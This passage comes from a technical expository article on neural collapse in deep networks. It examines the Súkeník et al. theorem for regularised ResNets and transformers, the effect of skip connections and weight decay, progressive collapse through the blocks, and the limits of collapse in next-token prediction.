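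This seems to conflict with Tirer and Bruna, who added ReLU to their model because they expected a linear layer to leave within-class spread nearly unchanged, but the two papers measure collapse differently. Suppose two classes have means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the examples of each class vary only in the second coordinate. Dividing that coordinate by ten reduces the trace ratio by a factor of 100. The pseudo-inverse measure, which Tirer and Bruna used, is zero before and after, because it includes only spread along the line that joins the means. How much the weight matrix appears to contribute to collapse therefore depends on whether the measure includes spread in other directions.

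A step can also be necessary even if it doesn't lower the trace ratio. The random ReLU map in the kernel model raises the ratio every time, yet the theory depends on it. In a trained network, ReLU may likewise rearrange the features so that the next weight matrix can discard the differences within a class. Measuring the ratio before and after each operation does not detect this contribution.

### How the weights relate to the gradients

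The remaining step is to connect $SV^\top$ to the AGOP. $W^\top W$ fully determines these factors, and *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* proposed that in a trained network this matrix is proportional to the AGOP with respect to the layer's input. In its experiments, the correlation between the two exceeded 0.97 in the first layer on various classification tasks. Beaglehole and colleagues instead compared $W^\top W$ with the square root of the AGOP and reported a high correlation in their networks.

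Some of this agreement is automatic. If the rest of the network computes $g(Wx)$, the chain rule gives

$$Q=W^\top\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla g(Wx_i)\,\nabla g(Wx_i)^\top\right)W ,$$

so any direction that $W$ deletes is missing from the AGOP too. In the balanced linear heads of the previous section, the relation is exact. There the AGOP at the last layer equals $W_L^\top W_L$, and at the layer before it equals $(W_{L-1}^\top W_{L-1})^2$, which is where a square root would come from.

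The correlation therefore does not show that the gradients shape the weights, since weights that collapse the features for some other reason would produce a similar AGOP. In the kernel model, by contrast, the AGOP is computed first and the transformation is derived from it.

The two transformations also differ in strength. If $W^\top W$ is proportional to $Q^{1/2}$, then $SV^\top$ stretches each direction in proportion to $Q^{1/4}$, whereas the kernel model stretches it in proportion to $Q^{1/2}$. Relative to the top direction, a direction whose eigenvalue in $Q$ is 10,000 times smaller than the largest shrinks by a factor of 100 in the kernel model and by a factor of 10 in the network.

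*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) lists deep neural collapse among the neural network phenomena that recursive feature machines reproduce, and proposes a modified version to close a remaining gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. Reproducing a phenomenon shows that a mechanism can produce it, but ordinary training could still produce the same pattern in another way, such as through the balance that weight decay creates between linear layers.

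In the kernel model, the angles between the centred class means became more regular over many layers, but in the trained networks, Beaglehole and colleagues saw strong progress only in the last layer. They attribute this to small initial weights, which strengthen the link between the weights and the AGOP but also favour low rank. Hidden layers are therefore least likely to have an orthogonal frame under the kind of training where the AGOP best describes their weights.

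## Residual networks and transformers

Skip connections change how depth affects collapse. In the models without them, greater depth favoured lower rank. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) that globally optimal ResNets and transformers with layer normalisation and weight decay instead approach last-layer collapse as depth increases. The theorem covers whole networks with actual inputs, any number of classes, and both squared error and cross-entropy. However, it applies only to global minima, and it establishes much less about the hidden layers than about the last one.

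### Blocks that add to their input

A residual block adds its result to its input, and the simplest one in the theorem computes

$$x\;\mapsto\;\mathrm{LN}\big(x+\sigma(Wx+b)\big).$$

If $W$ and $b$ are zero, the features pass through unchanged. LN stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each feature vector's entries from every entry and divides the result by the entries' standard deviation. The normalised vector has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries, and its entries sum to zero. In this section, $L$ is the number of blocks.

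Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ applies to all weight matrices except the one that first embeds the inputs, and biases carry no penalty. If $X$ holds the features that enter the last weight matrix $W_L$, the training objective splits into two parts:

$$\Big[\mathcal L(W_LX,Y)+\frac\lambda2\|W_L\|_F^2\Big]+\frac\lambda2\sum_{l<L}\|W_l\|_F^2 .$$

The part in square brackets is a one-layer model whose features are free, except that each feature vector must have length $\sqrt d$ and entries that sum to zero. All of its minima are collapsed. With cross-entropy, the class means form a simplex ETF. With squared error and no bias in the last layer, they form an orthogonal frame if $d$ is at least $K+1$.

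Because normalisation fixes the length of the features, weight decay cannot shrink them to zero, and the squared-error model has no threshold above which the zero network wins. The correct class gets a score of $d/(d+\lambda K)$, which is 0.9992 for ten classes, 64 entries and $\lambda=0.005$. (The formula in the paper's proof omits a division by $d$.)

The second part of the objective is never negative, so no network can achieve a lower objective than the one-layer model's minimum. If the hidden weights can produce the model's optimal features while keeping the second part near zero, the best network comes close to that minimum, and its last-layer features must then be close to collapsed.

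### Why depth makes the hidden weights almost free

A single number shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has to multiply an input of 1 by $e^a$. With skip connections, each of $L$ blocks can multiply by $1+a/L$, and the product approaches $e^a$ as $L$ grows. Each block needs a weight of only $a/L$, so the squared weights add up to

$$L\left(\frac aL\right)^2=\frac{a^2}{L},$$

which goes to zero. Without skip connections, each weight has to be $e^{a/L}$, which is close to 1 in a deep network, so the squared weights add up to at least $L$. The table gives the exact sums for $a=2$. In its last column, each block multiplies by two weights in turn before adding the result to its input.

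| Layers or blocks | No skip connections | Skip, one weight per block | Skip, two weights per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40.8 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 0.49 | 4.43 |
| 100 | 104 | 0.041 | 4.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,004 | 0.0040 | 4.00 |

For real data, Súkeník and colleagues built a network that moves one training example at a time. A group of blocks moves the example along a smooth curve towards the point where its class should end up. Each block's weight matrix responds to that example, and a negative bias keeps the result below zero for all the others, so ReLU outputs zero for them and the block doesn't move them. ReLU can only add non-negative amounts, which would rule out most directions of movement. The block therefore adds the desired step plus the same constant in every entry, and layer normalisation removes the constant. Once every example is near its destination, further blocks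 pull the examples in each class closer together, one class at a time.

The construction requires at least four feature entries and distinct training inputs. The labels don't have to be related to the inputs, so collapse would be just as optimal if the labels were shuffled.

It also uses blocks extremely inefficiently. If all $L$ blocks are used for the first stage, the bound on their penalty is $32\pi^2d\lambda N^2/(m^2L)$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ measures how well separated the examples are. For 50,000 images, 64 entries, $\lambda=0.005$ and $m=1$, the bound falls below 1 only when $L$ exceeds about 250 billion. A trained network moves all its examples at once and should need far fewer blocks, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at realistic depths.

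The rate of convergence follows from the same calculation. The total penalty falls like $1/L$, up to logarithmic factors. Near a collapsed solution, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as about $1/\sqrt L$. Halving this bound takes four times as many blocks. (One line of the proof for squared error gives a weaker power for the orthogonality of the weights. But the loss there contains the squares of the inner products between classes, which is enough for the stated rate.)

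### Attention

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image. Its attention layers update the vector at each position by adding a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Its other layers work like ResNet blocks. In the theorem, each labelled position counts as one example, and its context is the tokens up to that position.

The weights of the attention average depend on penalised matrices, and as these shrink to reduce the penalty, the average becomes uniform. A uniform average of word vectors loses their order, so it is the same for "dog bites man today" and "man bites dog today". Súkeník and colleagues avoid this with the position embedding, an unpenalised vector that the network adds to each token according to its place. They choose it so that normalisation scales each token by a different power of two, and the uniform average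 then still records the order. All attention layers after the first can be zero, and the rest of the transformer is then a ResNet.

The first attention layer is penalised too, so its weights have to shrink as the network gets deeper, which leaves different contexts closer together. The rate that the construction guarantees is therefore slower for transformers than for ResNets. The construction also needs at least $2V+2$ feature entries for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, although Súkeník and colleagues say that a bound independent of $V$ is possible. The results hold whether normalisation comes after each addition, as in the formula above, or at the start of each block, as in most current transformers.

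### Blocks with two linear layers

The theorem for constant weight decay covers blocks with one linear layer. Most transformer and ResNet blocks apply at least two, in the form $x+W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. The table shows what this changes. To multiply by $1+a/L$, the product of the two weights must be $a/L$, so each is $\sqrt{a/L}$. Their squares add up to $2a/L$ per block and $2a$ in total, at any depth.

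More generally, the distance a two-layer block can move the features is at most proportional to $\|W_1\|_F\|W_2\|_F$, and hence to the penalty on the two matrices. If a network's features are a small distance $\epsilon$ from collapse, moving them the rest of the way adds a penalty proportional to $\epsilon$ but improves the fit only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the added penalty exceeds the improvement in fit, so the best network stops short of collapse. Súkeník and colleagues sketch this argument but do not fully prove it.

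To restore the result, the weight decay strength $\lambda(L)$ must fall faster than $1/\log L$ as depth $L$ grows, for example like $1/L$, in every layer except the last, where it stays constant. Weakening the last layer's penalty at the same rate does not work. In an example with squared error and inputs that are already nearly collapsed, the remaining movement then raises the objective by an amount proportional to $\lambda\epsilon$ and lowers it by an amount proportional to $\lambda\epsilon^2$, so the network again stops short of collapse.

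For standard networks with constant weight decay, exact collapse is therefore not the limit. How far their optimum is from collapse depends on the data and is an open problem.

### What follows for earlier layers

In the 2024 counterexample by Súkeník and colleagues, the low-rank solution had a lower loss than deep neural collapse because its middle matrices could carry the features forward with smaller weights. With a skip connection, a block can pass on any arrangement of the features with all its weights at zero, so the low-rank solution loses this advantage.

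This gives a simple optimum for the deep version of the model with normalised features. The free features take the collapsed arrangement that is best for a single weight matrix, and every later block is zero. No other solution has a lower loss, because nonzero later blocks would only add to the penalty.

In a whole network, the same reasoning applies to any fixed number of final blocks. The squared hidden weights of the best network sum to at most about $C/L$ for some constant $C$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights of $q$ blocks can then move a feature vector by at most an amount proportional to

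$$\sqrt{\frac{qC}{L}} .$$

For the last five blocks, this bound goes to zero as the network gets deeper, so their features become arbitrarily close to the last layer's. For the last tenth of the network, $q=L/10$ and the bound stays at $\sqrt{C/10}$ at every depth. The theorem therefore does not guarantee collapse in a constant fraction of the layers. In the network that Súkeník and colleagues constructed, the first few examples of a class are already near their final positions when most of the class has not begun to move.

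Biases leave a further gap because they are not penalised. A block with zero weights can still add the same non-negative vector to all features. For example, suppose two class means are $(0.87,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.87)$, which are 150 degrees apart. Ignoring the centring step of the normalisation, adding $(0.5,0.5)$ to both and rescaling them to length 1 gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An orthogonal frame in one layer therefore does not guarantee one in the layer before, even if the weights between them are zero. The features of a class still coincide in the earlier layer, as long as the shift is shorter than the features. Súkeník and colleagues state that the final layers converge to neural collapse, but the argument from vanishing weights supports DNC1 better than DNC2, unless the biases of those blocks also vanish.

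DNC3 holds only trivially in these blocks. It allows rows of zeros, and in the limit all the rows are zero.

### Experiments with depth

To test whether the effect appears at ordinary depths, Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks and feature vectors with 64 entries. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained each network with cross-entropy loss for 5,000 passes through the data, using five random starts per setting. Weight decay was 0.005 for blocks with one linear layer and $0.005/L$ for blocks with two.

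Deeper networks came closer to collapse in all these settings. At larger depths, the distances fell roughly as a power of $L$, most clearly in the ResNets, which matches the form of the predicted rate. When Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets with two-layer blocks on MNIST and kept weight decay constant at 0.0025, the distances hardly changed with depth, which also fits the theory. Some language runs failed to converge, and the averages exclude them.

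These experiments vary the total depth and measure only the last layer, so they are not evidence for deep neural collapse. They also do not test whether the class means form an orthogonal frame, because they all use cross-entropy, for which the predicted shape is a simplex ETF. Their measure of NC2 uses the rows of the last weight matrix instead of the class means. On IMDB, which has two classes, this measure tests very little, because cross-entropy and weight decay together make the two rows exact opposites wherever training converges.

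*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that a six-layer vision transformer trained on MNIST, first with cross-entropy and then with squared error, came close to last-layer collapse. Its measure of within-class spread levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and did not fall below 0.01 in 800 passes through the data. The spread would level off above zero if the optimum stopped short of collapse, but slow training would produce the same pattern.

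### Progressive collapse along a straight line

The theorem does not determine how the features change through a ResNet. Wang, Gai and Zhang (2024), in *Progressive Feedforward Collapse of ResNet Training*, conjectured that collapse increases steadily from block to block. Under this conjecture, the within-class spread shrinks, the centred class means approach a simplex ETF, and nearest-mean classification becomes more accurate until the layer where it first classifies all the training examples correctly.

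They derive this from an assumption about the path of the features. If $h^{(0)}$ is the input of an example and $h^{(1)}$ its last-layer feature vector, the features in between are

$$h^{(t)}=(1-t)\,h^{(0)}+t\,h^{(1)},\qquad 0\le t\le1,$$

so each example moves in a straight line. The reason is that weight decay limits the total squared length of the steps, and the cheapest route between two points is a straight line in equal steps.

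If the last layer has collapsed, the distance from an example to its class mean shrinks by the factor $1-t$ along this path. The trace ratio then falls all the way to zero, provided that the centred class means at the end do not on the whole point away from those at the start. For instance, if the two sets of centred means have the same total size and are perpendicular, the ratio is

$$\frac{(1-t)^2}{(1-t)^2+t^2}$$

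times its value at the input. This factor is 0.9 after a quarter of the way, 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.1 after three quarters. The corresponding result for the angles is weaker. Its proof establishes a steady approach to a simplex ETF only in some unspecified stretch just before the end.

Wang and colleagues tested the conjecture on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CIFAR-100, with cross-entropy and weight decay of 0.0005. For MNIST they used a fully connected ResNet with ten blocks. In the convolutional ResNets they looked only at the last four or five blocks, where the feature dimension is constant. All three measures improved from block to block, in line with the 2023 measurements in ResNets. However, Wang and colleagues chose architectures in which nearest-mean classification succeeds only at the end, so their networks had no surplus layers. They also centred the class means,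 so their results are not evidence for or against DNC2. *Are All Layers Created Equal* points out that most empirical work on progressive collapse has used small networks and simple tasks, and extends this work to larger models and noisy data.

Súkeník and colleagues object that straight paths are impossible for some datasets. Suppose an example of class A must move from 0 to 2 on a line, while an example of class B must move from 2 to 0. If both follow straight paths at constant speed, they meet at 1 halfway through. Their features are then identical, so the network cannot separate them afterwards. It also cannot avoid the collision by swapping their destinations, because the labels fix where each example must go.

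Two lines rarely meet in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the assumption can still be a good approximation. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan linearised the blocks of trained ResNets and found that an input's successive representations do lie equally spaced along a line. Because of the objection, however, the assumption cannot be a general theorem about ResNets.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a model that penalises the squared distance between the last-layer features and the input data. Its optimum is never fully collapsed unless the data are. The apparent contradiction with the theorem of Súkeník and colleagues comes from a missing factor of $1/L$. Wang and colleagues replace the sum of the squared steps with the squared total distance $D^2$, but the squares of $L$ equal steps of length $D/L$ add up to $D^2/L$, the same reduction as in the example with $e^a$. With the factor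 restored, the penalty weakens with depth. Wang and colleagues found that the optimum approaches a simplex ETF when the penalty is weak, so the corrected model agrees with the theorem. Súkeník and colleagues make a different criticism of the model, that the link between weight decay and the distance travelled is only approximate.

### Do skip connections explain why collapse is common?

The theory of Garrod and colleagues favours low-rank solutions in deep networks, but such solutions did not appear in the 2020 experiments of Papyan, Han and Donoho. Garrod and colleagues suggested in 2026 that skip connections might explain this. Most of the networks in those experiments had skip connections, and the VGG networks, which have none and most resemble the model in the theory, showed the weakest collapse.

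The effect of depth in the two kinds of experiment fits this suggestion. Garrod and colleagues found that a deeper head without skip connections lowered the effective rank of the scores, whereas Súkeník and colleagues found that more residual blocks brought the last layer closer to a simplex ETF. But the two sets of networks differ in other ways, including normalisation and weight decay. The comparison with VGG has the same weakness, because VGG and ResNet differ in more than their skip connections.

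Skip connections are not necessary for collapse, since Rangamani and colleagues also observed it in plain perceptrons. Network width could also explain why training avoids low rank. A cleaner test would be to train the same head with and without skip connections and compare the rank of its class means. Garrod and colleagues leave the question to future work.

### Next-token prediction

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of a text, so each token in the vocabulary is a class. This task violates the theorem's assumption that identical contexts always have the same label. If a training text continues "Mary broke the" once with "window" and once with "vase", the network computes the same feature vector for two examples with different labels. That vector cannot equal both class means, and the best prediction gives each word a probability of one half. Súkeník and colleagues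 therefore do not generally expect neural collapse when contexts have several continuations. Tasks such as sorting reviews by sentiment satisfy the assumption.

The reduction to a one-layer model still holds in this case, because it works for any continuous loss and keeps identical contexts together. The best deep transformer approaches whatever arrangement is optimal in that model. This arrangement is collapsed in some symmetric settings, but usually it is not. Real text adds two obstacles. Some tokens are far more frequent than others, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the feature dimension, so neither an orthogonal frame nor a simplex ETF can fit.

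The assumption about labels may matter less for long contexts. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that a long context almost never occurs twice in the training data with different continuations, so its label is nearly one-hot. Full collapse would then place all contexts with the same next token at one point and discard what else they have in common. Yet language models do learn such shared structure, for example that the word after "Mary broke the" is probably a rigid object of medium size. In three artificial settings with one-hot labels, Zhao and colleagues found that features grouped by shared attributes early in training, although nothing in the labels rewarded this. They describe this geometry as transient, so how far a language model collapses depends on when its training stops.
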